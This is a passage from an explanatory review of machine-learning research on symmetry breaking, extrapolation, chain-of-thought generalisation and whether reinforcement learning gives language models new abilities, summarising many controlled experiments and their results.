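This doesn't work if the law is symmetric and every outcome is equally common in the data, because the data contain no asymmetry to learn. Xie and Smidt argue that networks designed to learn how far to depart from equivariance would stay symmetric in this case and fail to select one outcome.

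### Adding a random tie-breaker

For symmetric laws, Xie and Smidt keep the network equivariant and give it an extra input:

1. Find the stabiliser of the input.
2. Use it to look up a set of symmetry-breaking objects, such as arrows. Every transformation in the stabiliser, except doing nothing, must change every one of these objects.
3. Draw one object at random and feed it to the network together with the input.
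4. The input and the object together have no symmetry left, so the network can return a single asymmetric outcome.

For the double well, the objects could be the numbers +1 and −1. If the network returns 1 when it receives +1, equivariance guarantees that it returns −1 when it receives −1. Each run picks one minimum. The two runs together give the set {1, −1}, which a reflection leaves unchanged. (Some tasks need only part of the symmetry broken, and Xie and Smidt extend the method to those.)

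The objects must be chosen with care, because a choice that works for a shape in one orientation can fail when the shape is turned. In Xie and Smidt's main example, the task is to pick a corner of a triangular prism that stands on one of its triangles. An obvious choice is a pair of arrows, one pointing horizontally towards a corner of the triangle and the other pointing up or down. Turning the prism by 180 degrees about its vertical axis leaves its stabiliser unchanged, so the look-up gives the same arrows, and the horizontal arrow now points at the middle of an edge. When Xie and Smidt trained a network with these arrows and then turned the prism, the network's output did not point at any corner.

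Every rotation that leaves the stabiliser unchanged must therefore also leave the set of objects unchanged. Xie and Smidt used six horizontal arrows parallel to the edges of the triangle. They also gave the prism a handedness, like a glove's, so that its only symmetries were six rotations, one for each corner. After training on one arrow and one corner, the network returned the other five corners for the other five arrows.

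They also tested the network on a real material, barium titanate, whose cubic crystal distorts along one of six directions when it cools below 403 kelvin. The network returned no distortion without an arrow, but reproduced the bent bond angle of 171.80 degrees when given one.

All this assumes that we can detect the symmetry of the input and, for partial symmetry breaking, the symmetry of the output too. Xie and Smidt consider this a minor problem because detection algorithms exist for many kinds of data and only have to run once. Their argument is convincing for crystals, whose symmetries are often already in a database, but less so for photographs or text.

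Training can also need a different loss. If the data contain several of the tied outcomes, squared loss penalizes the network for matching an arrow with a valid corner other than the one in the training example. Xie and Smidt compared the output with every tied outcome and counted only the smallest error, but this becomes slow when there are many outcomes. They also prove that, for flat shapes with rotational symmetry, any scheme that uses objects such as arrows needs infinitely many of them for each outcome, so it can't do much better than random noise.

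### Relaxed equivariance, and symmetry that the input never had

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, propose a weaker requirement on the model, called relaxed equivariance. Transforming the input by g must still transform the output by g, but the model may also apply a symmetry s of the input. In symbols, f(gx) = g s f(x) for some s in the stabiliser of x, the set of transformations that leave x unchanged.

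In the double well, this allows the answer 1. Reflecting the energy curve leaves it unchanged, so the output stays at 1. The condition holds because s can be a second reflection that undoes the first. The answer −1 is allowed for the same reason.

Such a model can pick one answer, and it returns the same one every time. That is enough for someone who needs only one of several equally short routes. But Xie and Smidt object that the model gives no way to sample the other answers, and its output doesn't show that others exist. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh ran no experiments, and they note that the equations for the network's weights could take a lot of computation to solve when there are many transformations.

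An equivariant network's output can also have more symmetry than its input. Lin, Cen and colleagues call this "symmetry increase" in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026). Suppose a network takes three points evenly spaced around a centre and outputs a single arrow. Turning the points by 120 degrees or reflecting them across the plane they lie in leaves them unchanged. The arrow must stay the same under both, so its length must be zero. A zero arrow is the same in every orientation, so the output no longer shows even which plane the points lie in, although the input determines that plane without a tie.

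Lin and colleagues prove that, for a given input symmetry, each type of output has a minimum amount of symmetry, and they give an algorithm to compute it. To test this, they compared two networks' outputs for a shape and a rotated copy of it. The algorithm correctly predicted whether the outputs would differ by more than 10⁻³ or by less than 10⁻⁶. The smaller difference is rounding error, so in those cases the output had collapsed to the same value for both shapes. With real molecules, errors in predicting how easily an electric field distorts them were much higher when the network used types of output that had collapsed.

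The remedy is to choose output types that can hold more detail while keeping the network fully equivariant. But this doesn't help with a real tie, because even the most detailed output keeps all of the input's symmetry.

### Near-ties and continuity

Exact symmetry is rare when inputs consist of continuous numbers. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that for a finite group of transformations, the symmetric inputs have zero volume among all possible inputs. They still think symmetric inputs matter because some data are discrete (graphs, for example), physical systems often tend toward symmetric arrangements, and ReLU units can create symmetry inside a network by setting many different numbers to zero.

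Nearly symmetric inputs are difficult too, because most neural networks are continuous functions, meaning that a small enough change in the input changes the output only slightly. Suppose we tilt the double well by adding a small term εx to the energy. When ε is slightly negative, the right-hand well is lower and the correct answer is about +1. As ε rises past 0, the left-hand well becomes lower and the correct answer jumps to about −1.

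A continuous function cannot make this jump. If its output is near +1 at one tilt and near −1 at another, then by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value between them, including 0, at tilts in between. The theorem applies to any continuous model that outputs one number, whether or not the model is equivariant. It also applies to the driver and the tree. If the steering angle depends continuously on the tree's position, the car drives straight into the tree for at least one position.

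When an output has two or more dimensions, the path between two answers can go around the midpoint, but it still has to pass through points that are neither answer.

Training can narrow the bad range, but only by making the function steep. To go from +1 to −1 while ε changes by 0.01, the output must at some point change at least 200 times as fast as ε. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove a general version for equivariant models. If the output never changes more than k times as fast as the input, a transformation that moves the input by a distance d moves the output by at most kd, which is small when d is small.

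This is also one of their objections to adding random noise to the input, a common way of breaking symmetry. A little noise makes the input only slightly asymmetric, so a continuous network may need a lot of noise, which could make the network less accurate on new inputs.

The argument fails if the last step is a jump. For example, a classifier's probability for a label can rise smoothly from 1% to 99%, but software that reports the more likely of two labels switches its output at 50%. Jumps inside the network are riskier. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) warns that when a method for handling symmetry makes the network discontinuous, training becomes less stable and the network generalises less well.

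### Ranking tied items

A similar proof applies to rankings. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, Feys (2026) considers rules that turn standings with ties, plus further information such as match results, into a complete ranking without ties. A rule is anonymous if renaming the items renames them in the ranking and changes nothing else. Feys proves that no such rule can be anonymous if even one possible input has a symmetry that moves one item into another's place. If a symmetry swaps two tied items, the input gives no reason to put either one first.

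A classic example has three voters, who rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a produces the same three ballots, so an anonymous rule must give the same ranking as before. If that ranking puts a above b, the renaming implies that it also puts b above c and c above a. Then a is above itself, which is impossible. Putting b above a fails in the same way.

A rule can avoid this by leaving ties in place, letting names matter, drawing lots or using outside information. Feys shows that if ties are allowed, exactly one rule always ties items that a symmetry connects and always separates items that no symmetry connects. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the two requirements already define the rule.

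The theorem also covers only ties that come from a symmetry. If two restaurants are equally good but not interchangeable, the theorem allows a rule to rank them by distance from the river, although that may be a poor reason to prefer one. Similarly, a typed question with two options has to list one of them first. This breaks the symmetry, so a language model can favour the first option without contradicting the theorem.

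### Outputs that can hold a tie

Most of these limits apply to single outputs, and a model that outputs a set or a distribution avoids them. Equivariance still requires the output to be as symmetric as the input, but sets and distributions can meet this requirement. A reflection leaves the set {1, −1} unchanged, and also the distribution that gives each number a probability of one half, so an equivariant model can return that set or that distribution. For each corner of the square, the network that Smidt and colleagues trained output a signal over all directions. After training, this signal had two equal peaks, one for each possible rectangle, so the network represented the tie correctly even though it failed to produce a rectangle.

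Continuity doesn't prevent a model from expressing a tie either. As the double well tilts, the probability of +1 can fall smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 without the model ever having to give any probability to the answer 0.

Sampling from a symmetric distribution can also be easy. *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization* (2026) restates a known theorem that one can sample by drawing an object in a standard position and then applying a random transformation to it. For the double well, one takes the number 1 and chooses its sign by a coin toss.

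A model that outputs a distribution can still fail to express a tie if the distribution has the wrong form. The model that produced AA and BB output probabilities, but they could not represent the link between the two letters. Many trained generative models also return only a single draw, which hides the tie even if the distribution is perfect. To reveal the tie, the software has to draw several times or show the probabilities.

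## Experiments that control what a model has seen

The theorems about extrapolation and ties mostly concern idealised networks and rarely predict which rule an ordinary model will learn. One way to find out is to train a model from scratch on data the researchers generated themselves. Because they know every case the model has seen, they can say exactly what is new about a test. People outside the company that built a commercial language model can't do this, because a problem that looks new may have been in its training text.

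Controlling what a model has seen makes these experiments less realistic. The models are mostly small and the tasks artificial, and a model that has seen only one kind of data has no wider knowledge to use. Some researchers compromise by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on worked examples. They can then ensure that a test is new compared with those examples, but not compared with the model's original training data.

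### A puzzle that is too easy

Bhatia trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a million random boards of the 15 puzzle, each paired with a solution. It then solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it played exactly the same moves as the algorithm that produced the training solutions. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are over ten trillion possible boards.

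Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the full stop. The model stayed confident, giving its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, whereas Kang and colleagues' networks drifted towards the best constant guess on unfamiliar inputs.

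Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. Every training solution passes through nearly solved positions, but the model probably never saw one written out as a starting board. People who can solve hard boards can solve easy ones, because a hard board turns into an easy one along the way. Nothing in the model's training required it to treat a position reached partway through a solution the same way as that position written out as a starting board.

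### Two operations on short words

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used this design to study chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, consists of short strings of letters and two main operations:

- Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR.
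- Shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

A typical problem is to apply two operations in a row to a string, and the chain of thought is the string after the first operation. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters.

When the test used the same pair of operations as the training data, the models got the whole chain right 100% of the time. When they had seen both operations but not that pair, they got 0.01% right. When the test included an operation absent from training, they got none right.

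We can learn little from the last result, because no learner could work out what an operation does from training data that never shows it. The new pair is a fairer test. After training on every pair except shift followed by shift, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string for that pair and then almost always gave a wrong answer. But in their training data, a rotation always followed a shift in first place. A model that ignored the second instruction after a shift and always rotated would have made no mistakes in training, so that rule tied with the correct one. Zhao and colleagues found that the models did apply the most similar pair they had seen.

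Other models learned only rotation followed by shift and then had to apply the shift first. Their intermediate strings were always wrong, but they always reached the right answer because the two operations give the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN). So a correct answer did not mean that the model had followed the requested steps.

The models also failed on new lengths. After training only on four-letter strings, they got 0% right on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and they tended to add or drop letters to match the length they were trained on. Models that had seen only two-step problems could not do problems with one step or three. Changes of format also hurt performance, especially random symbols inserted into the question. However, a little further training quickly fixed the failures on new operations, even when only about 0.015% of the examples were of the unseen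 kind.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage", an imitation of patterns in the training data that fails outside them. They also fine-tuned existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and report the same trend. Their theorem supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because it only gives an upper limit on the error. This limit rises as the test data become less like the training data, but the error itself may stay low. Once the data differ enough, the limit is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible error.

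The experiments show that these models imitated very narrowly when their data never varied. If a model has seen only four-letter strings, nothing in its data indicates whether the answer should always have four letters or as many letters as the question. The experiments are much weaker evidence about models that have seen many lengths and thousands of procedures.

### Smaller steps

If models imitate the steps in their training data, the content of those steps should matter. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, either with answers only or with every step written out. One task was to count the routes along a row of squares, moving one, two or three squares at a time and avoiding forbidden ones. The other was to find the length of the longest increasing run of numbers in a list, where the run may skip entries.

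| Task | Lengths in training | Length in the test | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting routes | 20 and 40 | 30 | 21% | 81% |
| Longest increasing run | 4 and 16 | 10 | 14% | 75% |

The scoring was stricter for the models that wrote steps, because their intermediate results also had to be right. Even with 10 million examples, the other models reached only about 30% on the new length, though they were nearly perfect on the training lengths. Models trained on all the steps reached 55% to 75% with 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

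Route counting shows why the steps help. The total number of routes to a permitted square is the sum of the totals for the three squares before it. A model that writes down each total repeats the same small addition, however long the row is, whereas a model that writes only the answer has to do the whole calculation in a fixed number of layers.

Accuracy on new lengths fell when Wang and colleagues randomly removed half or more of the steps. In a third task, they fine-tuned an existing model to recover equations from observed values. It scored 95% on one set of new cases when it restated the relevant conditions at each step, and 13% when it did not.

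This is compatible with much of what Zhao and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues argue that writing out the steps turns an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones. The model may still be imitating, but the step it imitates works at any length. Their test lengths also lay between the training lengths, so these two tasks show that models can fail or succeed on a new length even within the range they were trained on.

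### Larger maps

Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, did test a model on larger maps than it was fine-tuned on. The model has to guide a player across a square grid to a treasure without stepping into a lake. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an existing model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 maps from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, and tested it on maps up to 10×10. In the harder tests, the treasure was too far from the start for both to fit on a 6×6 map.

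All the models in this table received the map as a list of coordinates. They differed in what they learned to write before the answer.

| Text before the answer | Accuracy on familiar sizes | Accuracy on larger maps with a distant treasure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 7% |
| A description of each move in words | 91% | 9% |
| Updated coordinates after each move | 93% | 75% |
| Coordinates and description | 95% | 83% |
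| The same, trained on every shortest route | 93% | 91% |
| The steps of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm | 98% | 74% |

The models' scores on familiar maps are close together, so readers could not have told from them which models could handle larger maps. LatentUM, another group's model that plans from a picture of the map, is a more extreme case. It scored 99% on familiar sizes and 4% in the harder tests.

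Many maps have several equally short routes, which are tied answers. Training on all the tied routes instead of one per map raised accuracy from 83% to 91%. In a separate test where every map was 10×10, it raised accuracy on long distances from 55% to 85%. A plausible reason is that a model trained on one route per map can learn accidental patterns in how a program chose that route.

However, the shortest routes in training had at most 14 moves, and even with the better formats accuracy collapsed once the shortest route needed more than about 15. The models had learned to handle bigger maps and greater distances, but not routes much longer than those in training. They also did badly on mazes that required detours. On larger maps where every shortest route used all four directions, the A* model scored 17%, and on those that needed at least eight turns it scored 1%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 more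 four-direction maps raised its score on such maps from 17% to 55%.

Neuhaus and colleagues started from existing models, so some of the ability may have come from earlier training. When they repeated the experiment with newer Qwen models, one with 2 billion parameters solved 78% of the larger maps with a distant treasure before any fine-tuning. Training it to write coordinates lowered this to 61%, and adding descriptions lowered it further, to 50%. Training with A* steps instead raised it from 78% to 83%. So fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can make a model worse at extrapolating.

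### When written steps hurt

Written steps help if each one is familiar, but every extra step is another chance to go wrong. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested this trade-off on more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". They fine-tuned existing language models to judge whether a statement was true or false. Some models learned to answer directly, and others learned to write out a proof first. They trained the models only on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements with longer proofs.

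The statements came from four families. Two were broad (they contained many different statements of a given size) and generally had shorter proofs. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on these. The direct models did better on the other two families, which were narrow. They led by as much as 50 percentage points on the narrow family built on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two), which can require extremely long proofs.

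The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a blog post about the study, explains that long proofs dilute the information the model needs. The evidence is from a simpler task, in which a one-layer network had to tell whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. Doubling the network's width doubled the length of chain that a model could learn if it answered directly, but multiplied it by only about 1.4 if the model wrote out the chain. Tong and colleagues point to a simpler problem on the logic statements themselves, where the models that wrote proofs gave fewer wrong verdicts but often reached no verdict at all.

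A true-or-false answer also does not show that a direct model worked through the problem, because in a narrow family of statements, some regularity in how they look may be enough to produce the answer. The models in these experiments copied fixed proofs. Many current reasoning models develop their own chains of thought through reinforcement learning, so those models may not run on in the same way.

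### A network that predicts orbits

In the experiments so far, the researchers judged a model by its answers to new problems of the same general type. But a model might predict well without having learned the law that produced its data. For example, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and this was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The same law covers tides and falling apples.

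Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer would make the same advance. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each giving the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. It predicted the next positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

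To find out what the network had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Choose the quantities that determine what happens next according to the theory. For Newton's theory these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state.
2. Generate many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state. For the orbits there were 100.
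3. Fine-tune the network on each data set separately and collect its predictions for other inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar predictions across the data sets, and inputs with different states get different ones. A comparison model that receives the state directly shows what is achievable.

Many rules can fit a small data set, so the network's predictions show which inputs it treats as alike. This network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

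Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predicted forces, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), includes a mass, m₁, but not the distance. For the comparison model, the program found Newton's law every time.

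A program of this kind always returns a formula, so the five strange formulas show that the network's predictions followed no simple law, not that the network contained five strange ones. The comparison model also had an advantage. The force depends on a planet's mass, which a network given only positions can hardly infer, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Some of the network's errors may therefore come from missing information, but that would not explain why the formulas failed to recover the effect of distance.

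The probe gave a similar result for the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves, but they did not rely on the exact board position. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, and a network can choose a legal next move without telling such boards apart.

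### Three changes that produced Newton's force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a list of numbers that started out random, so neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. In the trained network's internal numbers, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that does not represent how far apart two points are will struggle to learn a force that depends on distance.

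Liu and colleagues first entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because, with ordinary numbers, each small error in a predicted position affected the next prediction, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from small errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every data set size they tried.

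The network still did not learn Newton's force. When its input included up to 100 past positions, Liu and colleagues could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. Their third change was to limit the input to the current position and the one before it. The R² then rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

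The same type of network learned either description depending on how much of the past it could see, which is strong evidence against a general limit. The result also fits the idea of a tie between explanations, because the ellipse and the force law predict the same path for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. When the network could see far into the past, its inductive bias favoured ellipses. That bias is wrong only if the goal is to learn the force, since the ellipse correctly predicts more orbits of the same kind.

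The changes put in different amounts of physics. Entering coordinates as numbers tells the network only that nearby values mean nearby places, and the noise is a general remedy for accumulating errors. Limiting the network to two positions puts in much more. Over a short time step, Newton's law gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network that sees only those two positions must compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, to predict the third accurately. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law has this form. Their data were also simpler than Vafa and colleagues' data, with one planet at a time and the same strength of gravity in every system. If the sun's mass varied, two positions would not be enough to predict the third.

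Liu and colleagues speculate that a model needs the underlying mechanism to handle radically new situations. Adding a second sun would be a good test, because the planet's path would no longer be an ellipse but Newton's law would still hold. However, a network trained on orbits around one sun only needs to learn that sun's pull at each position, and its training data contain no examples of the pulls of two suns adding up.

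Choosing between models by prediction error, as researchers usually do, would not have led to a Newtonian model either. The networks that saw more past positions predicted more accurately, so a researcher who used this method to set the number of positions would have chosen a network that had learned ellipses.

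## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Most of the models in these controlled experiments learned by imitating worked answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model can therefore learn solutions that nobody showed it, though researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rewarding correct answers might teach a model solutions it could not produce before, which would be a form of extrapolation, or it might only help the model reach solutions it already produced occasionally in fewer attempts.

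Most experiments on this question use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close relative. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often 16, and each attempt usually scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. If every attempt fails, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

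### Counting what a model can solve at all

To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers compare pass@k before and after training. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each in 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one in 90% of attempts and the other in none.

| | Before training | After training |
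|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 2% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 99% | 50% |

(The 99% is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶.) The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve one of the problems. If training had instead raised the chance of solving some problem from zero to 5%, pass@256 on that problem would have gone from 0 to almost 100%. So whether a gain lasts at large k is evidence of whether training added new abilities or only sharpened existing ones.

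Pass@k can mislead in several ways. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has a pass@1024 of only 0.1% on it, so in practice a "new" solution is one that was too rare to find in k attempts. A model can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Averaging over easy and hard problems can hide a gain on the hard ones, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*.

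### The case for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the share solved in at least one of 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for an original model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in at least one of 256 attempts fell.

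Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had correct reasoning throughout, so lucky guesses do not explain its results. On a 2024 competition, the original model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Part of the gap between the two models arises because answers become less varied after reward training, but making the trained model's sampling more random closed only some of it.

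Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions raised the whole pass@k curve. The original model's limits could therefore be raised, but this kind of reinforcement learning did not raise them. However, the training runs were modest, and the models had probably already been trained on a lot of similar mathematics. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result.

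Even if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities that a model already has, it can produce large gains by teaching the model which of its methods to use. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic puzzles with two to five steps. In some puzzles the model had to find the result of a calculation, and in others the unknown starting number. One version of the model learned to work forwards, another learned to work backwards, and a third learned both methods but chose between them at random. All three scored about 80%. Reinforcement learning on puzzles with six to nine steps then raised the third version's score to at least 95%, because it learned to match the method to the puzzle. The other two levelled off at about 60% and 50% on these longer puzzles, and neither discovered the method it lacked.

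### When a shorter program also fits

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for the sharpening view. In its task, the model receives three pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after some change. The model must write a program that makes the change, using a small language of 119 operations such as rotating, cropping and recolouring. The program must also work on 22 further pairs. Before fine-tuning, the main model, Qwen3-8B, could not do this task at all.

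Ma and Anand first fine-tuned a model on 450 single-step programs, then applied reinforcement learning in four configurations. Its pass@64 on two-step programs never exceeded 1%. Without the reinforcement learning, the model had produced no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks, so there was almost nothing to reward.

They then added 100 two-step programs to the fine-tuning examples. Whether this helped depended on whether the examples really needed two steps, and they can fail to need them in two ways:

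- The program itself can be reducible. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as turning it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation.
- The three pairs can be uninformative. If every grid shown is symmetric, then mirroring and recolouring looks exactly like recolouring alone.

Ma and Anand tested all four combinations. To avoid uninformative pairs, they picked grids on which as many one-step programs as possible gave the wrong output. The table gives pass@64 on new two-step tasks.

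| Programs in the training examples | Grids chosen to rule out one-step programs | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Need two steps | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Reducible to one step | 0.6% | 0.1% |

(The 18.3% leaves out one of seven runs, in which training had failed. With it, the average is 16.4%.)

The uninformative grids create a tie between explanations in the training data, as when a network could tell stars and moons apart by either shape or location. A one-step program and a two-step program both fit the three pairs but give different outputs on other grids. Better-chosen grids break the tie, which is why the score rises from 6.9% to 18.3%. They can't break it for reducible programs, because the long and short programs give the same output on every grid. Both answers are equally correct, and a model trained on reducible programs gets no evidence that it ever has to combine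 two operations.

Adding more examples of the right kind steadily improved results, and 250 of them raised pass@64 to 33.6%. Reinforcement learning raised pass@64 by only 2.1 percentage points, from 20.4%, and had no detectable effect on pass@512.

Ma and Anand looked for the same effect in ordinary language, using questions meant to require two passages of text. A model trained on 500 questions that did require both scored 0.791 on new questions of that kind, compared with 0.752 for a model trained on questions that one passage could answer. The effect was much smaller here, and their method of sorting the questions was approximate.

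### The case for new abilities

Yuan and colleagues also studied combinations of known steps but reached the opposite conclusion. They invented meaningless names for 25 operations on strings, such as removing the vowels or reversing the order, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B until it could apply each one from its name. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that nest two operations, and tested it on operations it had not practised combining.

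Accuracy on problems with three nested operations rose from 5% to about 30%, and on those with four from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single operations left both near zero. With five nested operations, the lead over the model before reinforcement learning grew with more attempts, from 4 points at k = 1 to about 25 points at k = 1,024. On problems with one or two operations, the same model's lead shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had seen.

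The skill carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown and had practised nesting string operations scored 35% on puzzles with three numbers, compared with about 17% without the string practice.

Nesting may not have been new to the model. Llama had surely seen many nested functions in computer code, and the fine-tuning on single operations may have taught it to ignore nesting. After this fine-tuning, over half of its failures came from attending to only one of the operations. Part of the gain could therefore come from recovering an ability it already had.

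This doubt does not apply to models trained from scratch, such as the one in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). That model first learned single replacements in strings of letters, for example that "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". It then had to reduce a long string to one particular letter within a limited number of symbols, which was too few to reduce the hardest strings one replacement at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

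It did so by taking valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two replacements above. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could have used invalid shortcuts too. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts produced many invalid shortcuts, because that method copies everything in a successful attempt, including wrong steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it makes a step less likely if the step is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. Yuan and colleagues found a similar gap between the two methods. On three nested operations, reinforcement learning scored 27% and fine-tuning scored at most 2.6%.

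In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown puzzles to test separately whether models could learn to solve longer chains of familiar steps and new combinations of steps. They trained models on puzzles with three and four numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then reached a pass@32 of 68% on puzzles with five numbers and 41% on those with six. To test new combinations, they removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions, from the training data, and the model still learned to solve such puzzles.

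The original model could already write expressions of that form, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. So the training taught it when to use the form, which falls somewhere between sharpening and a new ability. Some forms stayed difficult, such as A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the complicated denominator. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression made of the other three, and 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by the other.

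In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned the rules of Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into a programming language that no model could have seen before. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct programs, didn't help. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 training steps, but by then the model occasionally wrote a fully correct program. They switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate rose sharply. The final model solved the whole family.

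A rise in pass@128 from 0 to 100% is hard to describe as sharpening abilities the model already had. The training method does not work on every kind of puzzle, though, since a harder family stayed at zero even with partial credit.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that predict where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. The model practised six complications separately, including gravity, moving containers and several balls. On combinations it had never practised, such as gravity in a moving container, it solved 60% to 70% of problems, compared with almost none before training. Its success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever. A correct simulation would handle that case too, so the model had probably learned to write code that works only for typical bounces.

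*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found the same failure on mathematics problems that needed a new strategy. But it also found that models that had mastered two skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both.

### Tasks just past the model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

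| Operations in the test problems | Original model, 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11–14 | Solves some | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |
| 15–20 | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 after training on 11–14 |

The gains in pass@128 reached 42%, but they disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard for the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities when the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

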